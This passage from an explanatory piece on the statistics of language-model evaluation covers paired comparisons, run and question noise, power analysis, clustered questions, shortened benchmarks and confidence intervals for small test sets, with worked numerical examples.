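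When the benchmark's questions are treated as fixed, pairing does not change the uncertainty in the difference between versions. Question difficulty then adds no uncertainty for the covariance to cancel, and the two versions' run-to-run noise is independent.

Counting answers makes the effect of pairing easier to see. With one run each, the two versions in the example would disagree on about 42 of the 200 questions. Version 2 alone would be right on 26 of them and version 1 alone on 16, so version 2 would lead by 10 questions, or 5 points. The other 158 questions don't help to decide which version is better. If their answers were unrelated, the two versions would disagree on about 94 questions, and the same lead of 10 would be much weaker evidence that version 2 is better.

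The sign test uses these counts to calculate the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each disagreement, would produce a lead this large. By this test, the lead of 10 is about 1.5 standard errors (10 divided by √42), close to the 1.6 from the variance formula (5 points divided by 3.2). Wang shows that the sign test, the variance formula and the bootstrap (which repeatedly draws new sets of questions from the existing ones) agree closely when the benchmark is reasonably large, so a tester can then use whichever is most convenient.

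With several runs, the tester averages each version's runs on each question, subtracts version 1's average from version 2's, and divides the standard deviation of the 200 differences by √200. In the example with five runs, that is 0.254/14.1, or 1.8 points. The result already includes both noises in the right proportions, so the tester needs the separate values of Q and R only to judge whether more runs would help.

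Estimating question noise separately requires subtracting the run noise that remains after averaging. With five runs, the variance of the 200 differences is about 0.065, of which 0.0355 is remaining run noise and only 0.029 is question noise. Skipping the subtraction would more than double the estimate of question noise. In Wang's test on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with five answers per question, omitting this correction gave errors of about 70 percent in the estimated question variance, even with 2,000 questions.

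Someone who has only two published scores can't do any of this, because the totals don't reveal which questions each version got right. The unpaired formula is then the only choice, unless the report also gives the correlation between the two versions' question scores. With that number, a reader can calculate

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. When these are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller works through such a case and puts the reduction at a third, but this seems to be a slip: the formula gives 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, where the paper has 1/9.

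Clusters can also affect a paired comparison. Subtracting one version's scores from the other's removes the difficulty that a passage poses for both, but the gain may still be larger on some passages than on others. Miller therefore applies the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if it is smaller than about 2.8 standard errors, a stricter standard than the usual 1.96. Treating the questions as independent left four of the nine gaps unresolved, and treating each subject as a cluster left six unresolved.

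It's debatable whether subjects should count as clusters. Clustering by subject treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects. That makes sense for a claim that one model is better at academic questions in general, but it overstates the uncertainty of a claim about these 14 subjects. Fourteen is also a small number of clusters for estimating a variance, although the count stayed at five or six in 99.9 percent of Kotawala's resamples of the subjects.

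### Why similar versions succeed on the same questions

All the benefit of pairing comes from the covariance, so its size depends on how much real models succeed and fail on the same questions. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models on popular benchmarks. Wang plotted the results of many models on MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified, with models ordered by overall accuracy and questions by difficulty. Models with similar overall scores also had similar success on individual questions.

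Wang's explanation is that today's language models learn from similar data, with similar designs and training methods, so a question that needs a rare fact or a long chain of steps is likely to be hard for all of them. These aren't necessarily the questions a person would expect to be hard. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its statistical analysis of 22 models, found that the difficulty levels assigned by the writers of GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Earlier models' results are therefore a better guide than the difficulty labels to where two versions will agree.

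The correlation of 0.9 in the example is higher than Anthropic's range of 0.3 to 0.7 because it is between lasting success rates, which exclude run noise. Single answers correlate less because each contains run noise that the other version doesn't share. In the example, scores from one run would correlate at only 0.56, which is within Anthropic's range, and averages over five runs would correlate at 0.80. A low correlation in single-run data is therefore weak evidence that different questions are hard for the two versions.

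Successive versions from one developer probably agree more than unrelated models do, since they tend to share much of their training data and methods. But heavy extra training in one area could make a new version much better on some questions and worse on others, which would lower the correlation. If the correlation were 0.5 in the example, the paired standard error would be 4.0 points with one run and 3.0 with five, so the 5-point gain would not be significant even after five runs.

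Pairing helps on real leaderboards, but the benefit varies. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. An unpaired comparison needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one to detect the same gap, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The ratio in the example is 2.3. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found a smaller benefit. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.28. Those models came from three developers and scored only 24 to 29 percent. At that level, many of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which would weaken the correlation between the models' results.

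### How much repetition helps

Pairing reduces question noise but not run noise. Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and settings, in results first posted in December 2025. Run noise usually exceeded question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half the standard error from run noise.

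Wang's figures for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with only 164 questions, show that this has a large practical effect. The table applies to two models that each solve about half of the questions.

| Method | Standard error of the difference, in points | Smallest significant difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
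| Paired, many runs averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Averaging alone leaves the question noise, and pairing alone leaves the run noise, so with either one the smallest significant difference is still 8 points. Detecting differences of 2 to 4 points requires both.

The benefit can be even larger when two versions are closely related. Wang compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, both starting from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. The paired question noise was only about a sixth of the run noise. With one answer per question, the better method led by 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. The five checkpoints were slightly different models, so this isn't quite the same as running one model five times, but it averages out most of the same chance variation.

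These measurements also explain Wang's rule of thumb that a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score. Wang found that success rates on individual questions often follow a U-shaped curve, with many questions that a model nearly always solves, many that it almost never solves and fewer in between. For the curve Wang uses, question noise and run noise each make up half of the variance of a single score. If two versions have the same success rate on every question, the question noise cancels in the difference, and the run noise from the two versions adds up to the variance of a single score. In the example, the standard error is 3.2 points for the paired difference and 3.5 and 3.4 points for the single scores.

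Wang notes some exceptions. Two entries on SWE-bench Verified had unusually little noise between them because one system had applied a fixed filter to its answers instead of generating new ones. Models' results are also closer to independent on multiple-choice tests where they do little better than guessing. Wang didn't correct for clusters of related questions, so benchmarks with many such questions may have more question noise than these measurements suggest.

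Zhou and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They calculated the largest factor by which repetition could reduce the variance of a score, which is the variance with one run divided by the variance with endless runs:

variance ceiling = (Q + R)/Q = 1 + R/Q

The ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across the 14 models, with a median of 1.34. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14 percent for the median model and by 23 percent at most. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80 percent of problems, so repetition had little variation to average out.

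Both findings can be right because Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to one model's score, which contains all the question noise, while Wang's comparison applies to the difference between two models, where pairing has already removed much of it. In the example, version 1's ceiling is 0.24/0.15 = 1.6, within the range that Zhou and colleagues measured, and endless repetition narrows the interval for its score by 21 percent. For the paired gain, the variance falls from 0.207 with one run to 0.029 with endless runs, and the interval narrows by 62 percent.

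Temperature probably also contributes to the gap. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 wherever the provider allowed, which makes a model's answers fairly consistent. Wang's finding is clearest at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, and the relative size of the two noises reversed at 0.2 on the coding benchmark CRUXEval. Zhou and colleagues say that their ceilings are specific to their settings, and that a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would have a higher ceiling.

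Their published results allow a rough check. For three pairs of neighbouring models, they report how often the higher-scoring one stayed ahead in a paired bootstrap, which is enough to estimate the paired standard error and split it into question noise and run noise. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs would narrow the paired intervals by very roughly 17, 32 and 35 percent. Consistent with the formula, each reduction is larger than the most that repetition could achieve for either model's own score, but all three are well below the 62 percent in the example. The models in these pairs come from different developers, and their strengths differ more than those of closely related models. A tester can expect repetition to help most when comparing similar versions at an ordinary temperature, and much less when comparing unrelated models at a low temperature.

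With only 99 problems, Zhou and colleagues could not resolve 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking at the 95 percent level, even with pairing and five runs. The three gaps they could resolve were 6.9, 7.1 and 8.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 86.7 percent, but it finished first in only 57 percent of the bootstrap samples. More runs would help somewhat with the close pairs, but they would not reduce the noise from the choice of questions. How to divide a budget between more questions and more runs depends on what each costs.

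### Comparing more than two versions

Ranking models also raises the risk of false discoveries, because each additional comparison is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. Four models form six pairs. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models with 400 shared questions, testing each pair at the 5 percent level produced at least one false finding 19 percent of the time. The chance would be about 26 percent if the six tests were independent, but they aren't, since each model appears in three of the pairs.

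The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. In the same simulation, it reduced the chance of at least one false finding to about 4 percent. The correction also lowers power, because each real difference must pass a stricter test.

In the comparison of six small models on MMLU-Pro, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly in paired tests before the correction and 3 did afterwards. One of the three remained a close call. A different but equally defensible model of the same data gave the difference between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected limit of 0.0033. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models are equally good.)

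Another approach is to run a single test of whether any of the models differ, and to compare individual pairs only if it detects a difference. This test should also match answers by question. On the MMLU-Pro data, it gave a p-value of 0.0005 with matching and 0.013 when it treated all the answers as unrelated.

Software can lose the benefit of pairing without warning if the statistical model has no term for the individual question. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model that included the subject of each question but not the question itself. The standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, about the same as without pairing. Adding a term for the individual question reduced it to 1.30 points.

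These corrections are unnecessary when a tester decides in advance to compare one new version with one old version on one benchmark. If a developer tests many candidate versions and announces only the best, the tests of the unannounced candidates also count as comparisons.

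## How many questions and runs a given gain requires

A tester who has settled which two versions to compare can also work out, before spending anything on the test, how large a gain it is likely to detect. Statisticians call this a power analysis. Miller gives the formula for a paired comparison:

n = (z_sig + z_pow)² × [Q₁ + Q₂ − 2C + R₁/m₁ + R₂/m₂] / δ²

Here n is the number of independent questions, and δ is the true gain the tester wants to detect, written as a fraction (0.03 for 3 points). The expression in square brackets is the variance of the gain on a single question. It combines the two versions' variances between questions (Q), their covariance (C), and each version's run variance (R) divided by its number of runs (m). The value of z_sig depends on the significance level (1.96 for 5 percent), and z_pow depends on the power (0.84 for 80 percent).

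The two values add up because the measured gain has to clear a line. It counts as significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain sat exactly on that line, chance would push the measured gain below it half the time, and the power would be only 50 percent. To clear the line four times in five, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, at 2.8 in total. Turning the formula round therefore gives the minimum detectable gain:

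minimum detectable gain = 2.8 × standard error of the gain

A tester who must not miss a real gain may want more than 80 percent power. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) multiplies the smallest gain detectable at 80 percent power by 1.16 to get the smallest detectable at 90 percent, and by 1.29 for 95 percent.

Miller's first worked example assumes no run noise and a variance of 1/9 in the square brackets, so detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The 1/9 comes from the apparent error in calculating how much pairing reduces the variance, and the corrected value of 1/12 gives 727 questions. Run noise raises the requirement to about 3,600 questions if difficulty is evenly spread and each version answers every question once, which makes the run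 variance 1/6 per version.

The second example has 198 questions and does include run noise. Raising the number of runs from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points (from 12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected variance). Even with ten runs, a benchmark this size would probably not detect a gain of three or four points.

The invented example with 200 questions, where version 2 leads by 5 points, gives these results:

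| Comparison | Minimum detectable gain, in points | Chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points | Questions needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 13.5 | 18% | 4,077 |
| Paired, one run | 9.0 | 34% | 1,803 |
| Paired, five runs | 5.0 | 79% | 564 |
| Paired, endless runs | 3.4 | 99% | 255 |

Low power also distorts the gains that are significant. In the paired comparison with one run, a measured gain has to reach 6.3 points to be significant. If the true gain is 3 points, every significant result in the right direction is at least double the true gain.

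Some published thresholds ignore statistical power, so they understate the true gain needed for reliable detection. Wang's threshold of 11 points for an unpaired comparison on HumanEval is the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant. A true gain of 11 points would produce a significant result about half the time, and 80 percent power requires a true gain of about 15 points.

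### How many runs a fixed benchmark needs

Often the questions are already fixed and the tester can only choose the number of runs. For this case Bjarnason and colleagues use a simpler formula:

runs per version = 2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the whole-benchmark score from run to run. The factor of 2 is there because both versions contribute run noise. The columns below use the lowest, median and highest σ that the team measured on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the entries are the runs each version needs for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level.

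| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median σ, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36, or 18,000 attempts by each version. Stricter standards require more runs. For a 2-point gain, 95 percent power takes 15 runs instead of 9. A tester who makes five comparisons and applies the Bonferroni correction has to test each at the 1 percent level, which takes 14 runs at 80 percent power.

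These run counts are approximate because they grow with the square of σ, which is itself an estimate. A standard deviation from ten whole-benchmark scores is uncertain by about a quarter, so the 36 runs could be anywhere from about 20 to 56. The entries of 1 assume that the tester already knows σ, because one total score isn't enough to estimate it.

The formula accounts for run noise but not the choice of questions, so it applies to gains on a fixed benchmark. If two versions differ from task to task as much as those in the 200-question example, the choice of tasks alone gives the gain a standard error of about 0.8 points on a 500-task benchmark. Thirty-six runs would detect a 1-point gain on those 500 tasks, but only a gain of about 2.4 points across coding tasks of this kind, and no number of runs would lower that figure below 2.1. The choice of tasks adds less error when the models are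 closely related. In Wang's comparison of two training methods on this benchmark, question noise was about a sixth of single-run noise. At that ratio, 36 runs would detect a gain of about 1.4 points across the wider population of tasks.

With the 200-question benchmark, eight runs per version are enough to detect a 3-point gain on those questions, but no number of runs is enough to detect a 3-point gain on similar questions in general.

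### Dividing a budget between questions and runs

In the 200-question example, a tester can detect a 3-point gain in the wider population with 1,803 questions run once each or 564 questions run five times each. The first option takes 1,803 attempts per version and the second takes 2,820. A tester who can get more questions for free, as is usually the case when testing on part of a very large benchmark, should therefore run each question once and keep adding questions.

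But good questions are rarely free. Somebody has to write each one, check the answer and make sure that it hasn't leaked into training data. Zhou and colleagues bring this cost in by assuming that the budget pays once for each question and again for each attempt. The variance of one model's score is then smallest at

best number of runs = √( R/Q × cost of a new question / cost of one attempt )

In the paper's data from 99 LeetCode problems, R/Q was 0.28, so five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost as much as about 88 attempts. The paper gives about 3.5 attempts as the cost above which repeated runs are worthwhile. The formula reaches one run at that cost, but runs come in whole numbers, so two runs beat one only when a new problem costs more than about 7 attempts.

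Comparing versions moves the balance towards repetition, because pairing has already removed much of the question noise. For a paired gain, the ratio R/Q becomes (R₁ + R₂)/(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2C), and the cost of one attempt becomes the cost of an attempt by both versions. In the 200-question example, R/Q is 0.6 for version 1's own score and 6.1 for the gain. Suppose that a new question costs as much as ten attempts, and that the whole budget would pay for 4,000 attempts:

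| Runs per version | Questions the budget allows | Minimum detectable gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 286 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 133 | 5.3 |

The formula gives 5.5 runs as the best number, but anything from about four to ten does nearly as well. Zhou and colleagues also found that using too many runs loses little precision. With five runs, their intervals would be only 1.3 percent wider than the best possible if problems cost ten times as much as assumed, and 9 percent wider if they cost a tenth as much. Rough cost estimates are therefore good enough, which helps because real costs vary by problem and model.

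The tester can estimate Q and R from a pilot, a small trial before the main test. The pilot needs at least two runs per question, because one run can't separate the two kinds of noise. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach by running a pilot on half of their problems and predicting the variance ceiling (1 + R/Q) on the other half. With two or three runs, the typical error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large relative to the median ceiling of 1.34. Using all five runs still left an error of 0.16. A pilot this small can show whether repetition is nearly useless or clearly useful, but not whether four runs or six would be best.

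### Independent sources of questions

The n in Miller's formula counts independent questions. When questions come in clusters, Miller replaces each variance in the formula with its clustered version and advises sampling whole clusters when running a pilot on part of a benchmark. Miller's planning example is only a calculation, so it doesn't show how well such plans work on real results.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how much a score varies when the same number of problems is drawn from fewer sources. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu compared different ways of picking 100 of them. With 100 templates and one problem from each, the standard deviation of the score across selections was 2.7 points. It rose to 3.9 points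 with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10, although the number of problems and the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same.

The textbook rule for this loss is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (V − 1) × ρ

V is the number of problems from each source, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a source, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Qiu's pilot gave a ρ of 0.74. At that value, ten problems from each of ten templates have a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Writing more variants of each template hardly helps, since with 20 templates, going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2 percent.

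The pilot used templates from 15 original questions, and Qiu checked its predictions on templates from 85 others. The design effect predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates, instead of spreading them over 100, would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52. The rule assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas selecting 100 used up a large share of the pool, which made that selection less variable than the rule predicts. A formula that accounts for the size of the pool gave 3.49. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and single splits missed by up to 16 percent. The pool-size correction is appropriate for estimating the score on that particular pool, while the simple factor of 2.8 is appropriate for claims about templates in general.

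Planning requires no new runs if earlier models' results on each question are public. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu used ten randomly chosen public submissions to plan 40-task tests for 119 others. Repositories matter much less than templates, with a ρ of about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from just two repositories still raised the standard deviation by 25 percent, so they were only as informative as about 26 tasks drawn at random. The prediction from the ten earlier submissions was 27 percent, and using only three was nearly as accurate. The loss of precision varied between submissions, so the prediction holds for a typical one but could be inaccurate for a particular model.

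A test with too few sources is hard to fix afterwards. The usual method estimates the differences between sources from the test's own data, which is impossible if all 40 tasks come from one repository. In Qiu's trial, nominal 95 percent intervals from that method never contained the true score, while intervals that used ρ from the earlier submissions contained it about 94 percent of the time.

Qiu measured the spread of single scores, so the figures don't apply directly to gains. Pairing cancels part of a hard template's effect, so concentration probably increases the spread of a paired gain less. A developer who has kept the question-level results of the last two versions can calculate ρ from the per-question differences and use it to plan the next comparison.

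### Shortened benchmarks

Some researchers have tried to get the same information from far fewer questions by choosing them well. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, from only 100 of them, with an average error under 2 points. They started from the recorded answers of earlier models and fitted a model from educational testing, item response theory, to those records:

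probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(β − αθ))

Here θ is the language model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how strongly success depends on ability. The version in the paper allows several kinds of ability at once. The method sorts the questions into 100 groups with similar values of α and β and picks one representative question from each. A new model's answers to those 100 questions are enough to estimate its ability, and the formula then gives its probable results on the rest.

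An average error of 2 points is good for a single score, since a score from 100 randomly drawn questions would typically be off by about 4, but it is much too large to detect small gains. If the errors are normally distributed and independent for the two versions, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the minimum detectable gain is about 10 points. Successive versions may well share part of the error, which would lower both figures, but this can't be assumed without checking.

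Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used the recorded results of hundreds of open models to measure how often a shortened benchmark ranks two models in the same order as the full one. For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, no method of choosing ten questions got the order right more than 65 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. With 500 questions, many methods, including random sampling, were right more than 90 percent of the time. Careful selection clearly helped only in very short tests, and random sampling was competitive from about 250 questions.

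Yauney and colleagues call a ranking consistent if it agrees with the full benchmark 80 percent of the time, which is a far weaker standard than 80 percent power. Ordering two models correctly 80 percent of the time requires a true gap of 0.84 standard errors, while finding a significant difference that often requires 2.8. With random sampling, meeting the stricter standard for the same true gap takes about eleven times as many questions. Even by the weaker standard, the shortest of the shortened benchmarks do not consistently rank models that are close together.

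Wang objects to these methods because, when run noise is high, a small number of questions can't give a reliable signal, however well chosen. Suppose that, in the 200-question example, a perfect method could find 100 questions that removed all the question noise from the comparison. With one attempt per question, run noise would still leave a standard error of 4.2 points. Sixteen runs would bring the minimum detectable gain down to 3 points, so Wang's claim is too strong if the tester can repeat the questions. But 16 runs of 100 questions are 1,600 attempts, hardly fewer than the 1,803 that a random selection needs with one run each. The method would save many attempts only if models answered the chosen questions very consistently.

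Selection also relies on new models resembling old ones, but a new version is usually meant to be better than its predecessors. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests this by building the subsets on weaker models and using them on the strongest 30 percent. A plain random sample did better than every selection method except one, from which it was statistically indistinguishable. When the new models resembled the old ones, selection did better. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) proposes a compromise called BestRand, which uses a few earlier models' full results to choose among random subsets. It did best when only a few earlier models were available and was comparable to the strongest alternatives when there were hundreds or thousands.

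The same sample-size calculation applies to very hard tasks once models solve some and fail others, even if no model can solve them by luck. Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, has fewer than 100. With 100 tasks like the questions in the example, one run each and a paired comparison, the minimum detectable gain is about 13 points.

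### When the test finds no significant gain

Suppose the two versions answer the 200 questions five times each, and version 2 leads by 1 point with a standard error of 1.8. The gain is not significant, but the result does not rule out a true gain of 3 points, which would produce a measured gain of 1 or less about 13 percent of the time. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 1 + 1.645 × 1.8, or about 4 points. Only true gains larger than that would produce a result this low less than 5 percent of the time.

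To show that two versions are practically equal, the tester needs an equivalence test, which assumes that they differ meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest change that wouldn't matter, and then has to show that the true change lies inside it. With a margin of 3 points, this means rejecting both a gain of 3 points or more and a loss of 3 points or more, each at the 5 percent level. The tester can reject both exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval, which leaves out 5 percent at each end, lies between −3 and +3 points. In the example that interval runs from −2 to +4 points, so the test doesn't show that the versions are practically equal.

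The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, they can choose a margin that the result will pass, such as 4.5 points, and declare the versions equivalent. Kaplan, who compares language models before and after further training, reports the smallest margin that each result would have passed, about 4 points in the example, so readers can judge whether a change of that size matters. Kaplan also gives 5 points as a reference, but states that it was a planning figure and that no margin was fixed before the measurements. Such results are useful as bounds, but they are weaker evidence of equivalence than a test against a margin set beforehand.

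An equivalence test takes at least as much planning as a test for a gain. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the 90 percent interval extends almost 3 points on either side of the measured gain. An equivalence test with a 3-point margin could therefore succeed only if the two versions' scores were almost the same. With five runs each, two equally good versions would need about 616 questions to pass the test 80 percent of the time.

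When the concern is a dangerous capability, a loss doesn't matter, so the tester needs only the upper half of the test, which rules out a gain. If the two versions are equally good, about 445 questions with five runs each are enough to exclude a 3-point gain with 80 percent power. If the new version is 1 point better, excluding a 3-point gain takes about 1,000 questions, because the true gain is closer to 3 points.

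## Small test sets and scores near 0 or 100 percent

The intervals and sample sizes so far mostly rely on the normal approximation, which treats a score as a draw from a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large tests, but the approximation becomes inaccurate when a test has few questions or the score is near 0 or 100 percent.

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its score p is 0, so p(1 − p) and the standard error are also 0, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, that interval means the model can never do the task, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail 20 times in a row about 12 percent of the time. The interval is hardly better after one success in 20, because it runs from −5 to 15 percent and a success rate can't be negative.

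*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this happens with real results. One example is a 20-question benchmark from the software company LangChain, in which a model spells out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. The usual formula gave some models intervals of zero width and others intervals that extended past 0 or 100 percent. Tests this small are becoming more common because hard questions are expensive to write. Even FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark with around 300 problems, has fewer than three in some of its 23 categories.

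### How often the usual interval misses

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests to measure how often an interval contains the true success rate, which statisticians call its coverage. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent and generated 200 tests for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval had a coverage of only 92.5 percent. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives a coverage of about 77 percent with 10 questions and about 50 percent with 3.

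Most of the shortfall comes from tests where the model gets every question right or every question wrong. In both cases the interval has zero width and misses the true success rate. When true success rates are evenly spread, every number of right answers is equally likely, so these cases make up 2 of the 11 possible results on a ten-question test. With 100 questions they make up only 2 of 101, but they still account for about 2 of the 2.5 missing percentage points.

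When a model fails all 20 questions, the bootstrap doesn't help, because every resample also contains 20 failures. In the simulations, its coverage was also well below the stated level.

### Three intervals for small samples

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but changes where the standard error comes from. The usual method calculates it from the measured score. Wilson's method goes through every possible true success rate θ, calculates the standard error that θ would produce, and keeps θ if the measured score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The limits are the two solutions of

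(p − θ)² = z² × θ(1 − θ)/n

where n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. Solving for θ gives

Wilson interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is the score the model would have had with about two more successes and two more failures, so it is closer to 50 percent than the measured score is. For 0 successes in 20 attempts, the interval runs from 0 to 16 percent.

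The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the bell curve and uses the exact probabilities of each count. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result as low as the measured one would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which a result as high would occur 2.5 percent of the time. After 20 failures the calculation is short, because a model with success rate θ fails every time with probability (1 − θ)²⁰. A tester who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5 percent on that side:

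(1 − θ)²⁰ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 14 percent. This bound is the relevant figure when the task is dangerous, and 20 failures are too few to make it low. Bringing it below 1 percent would take 299 failures with no successes. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method used here guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, but actual coverage is usually higher, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

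The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian, so the tester starts with a probability distribution for the true success rate (the prior) and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the updated distribution (the posterior) after S successes and F failures is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. The 95 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the posterior. It is called a credible interval and, unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95 percent probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

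| Method | 0 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0 to 0% | 2 to 58% | 30 to 90% |
| Wilson | 0 to 16% | 11 to 60% | 31 to 83% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 17% | 7 to 65% | 26 to 88% |
| Beta-Bernoulli, uniform prior | 0 to 16% | 11 to 61% | 31 to 83% |

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta-Bernoulli interval. Both had close to the right coverage at every test size.

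### The dispute over the normal approximation

Miller's formulas for standard errors, clusters and paired comparisons all depend on the normal approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues object to using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. They don't give an exact cut-off because it would depend on the case. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so a tester who adopts them never has to decide whether a test is large enough for the normal approximation.

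The choice between the usual formula and Wilson's makes little difference on the tests Miller mostly has in mind. He advises benchmarks of at least 1,000 questions, and even at 200 questions, the interval for a score of 60 percent is 53.2 to 66.8 percent by the usual formula and 53.1 to 66.5 by Wilson's. But the score can matter as much as the number of questions. For 196 right answers out of 200, the usual interval is 96.1 to 99.9 percent and Wilson's is 95.0 to 99.2. A buyer who can tolerate a failure rate of 4 percent would accept the model based on the first interval but want more data based on the second.

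Miller's approach also extends easily to partial credit and averages over several runs, whereas the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals need independent results that are either right or wrong. Both approaches have more trouble when questions are related. In the small simulated tests, intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors also contained the true value too rarely, and only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster of related questions its own success rate did well at every test size.

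The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that their Beta-Bernoulli method assumes, which guarantees that its average coverage is right. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, though their coverage was still generally no worse than the normal approximation's. The Wilson interval did well in the main simulation without such a built-in advantage.

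The objection is also weaker for successive versions of a model. In the main simulation of paired comparisons, the two models' success rates were unrelated, so they differed by 33 percentage points on average. When Bowyer and colleagues made the two models equally good, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval was more reliable when the success rates differed more.

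| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One score on several hundred questions, not near 0 or 100 percent | Usual formula |
| One score on few questions, or near 0 or 100 percent | Wilson or Beta-Bernoulli |
| A safety limit that needs guaranteed coverage | Clopper-Pearson |
| Few questions, in clusters | Bayesian model with a success rate for each cluster |
| Two versions on the same few questions | Paired Bayesian model |
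| Two versions on separate small tests | Bayesian interval for the difference |

Some researchers who prefer non-Bayesian methods have reached a similar position. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package with a non-Bayesian framing, but concedes that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. It also argues that having no measure of uncertainty is a far greater risk than choosing the wrong school of statistics.

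### Three completions against six

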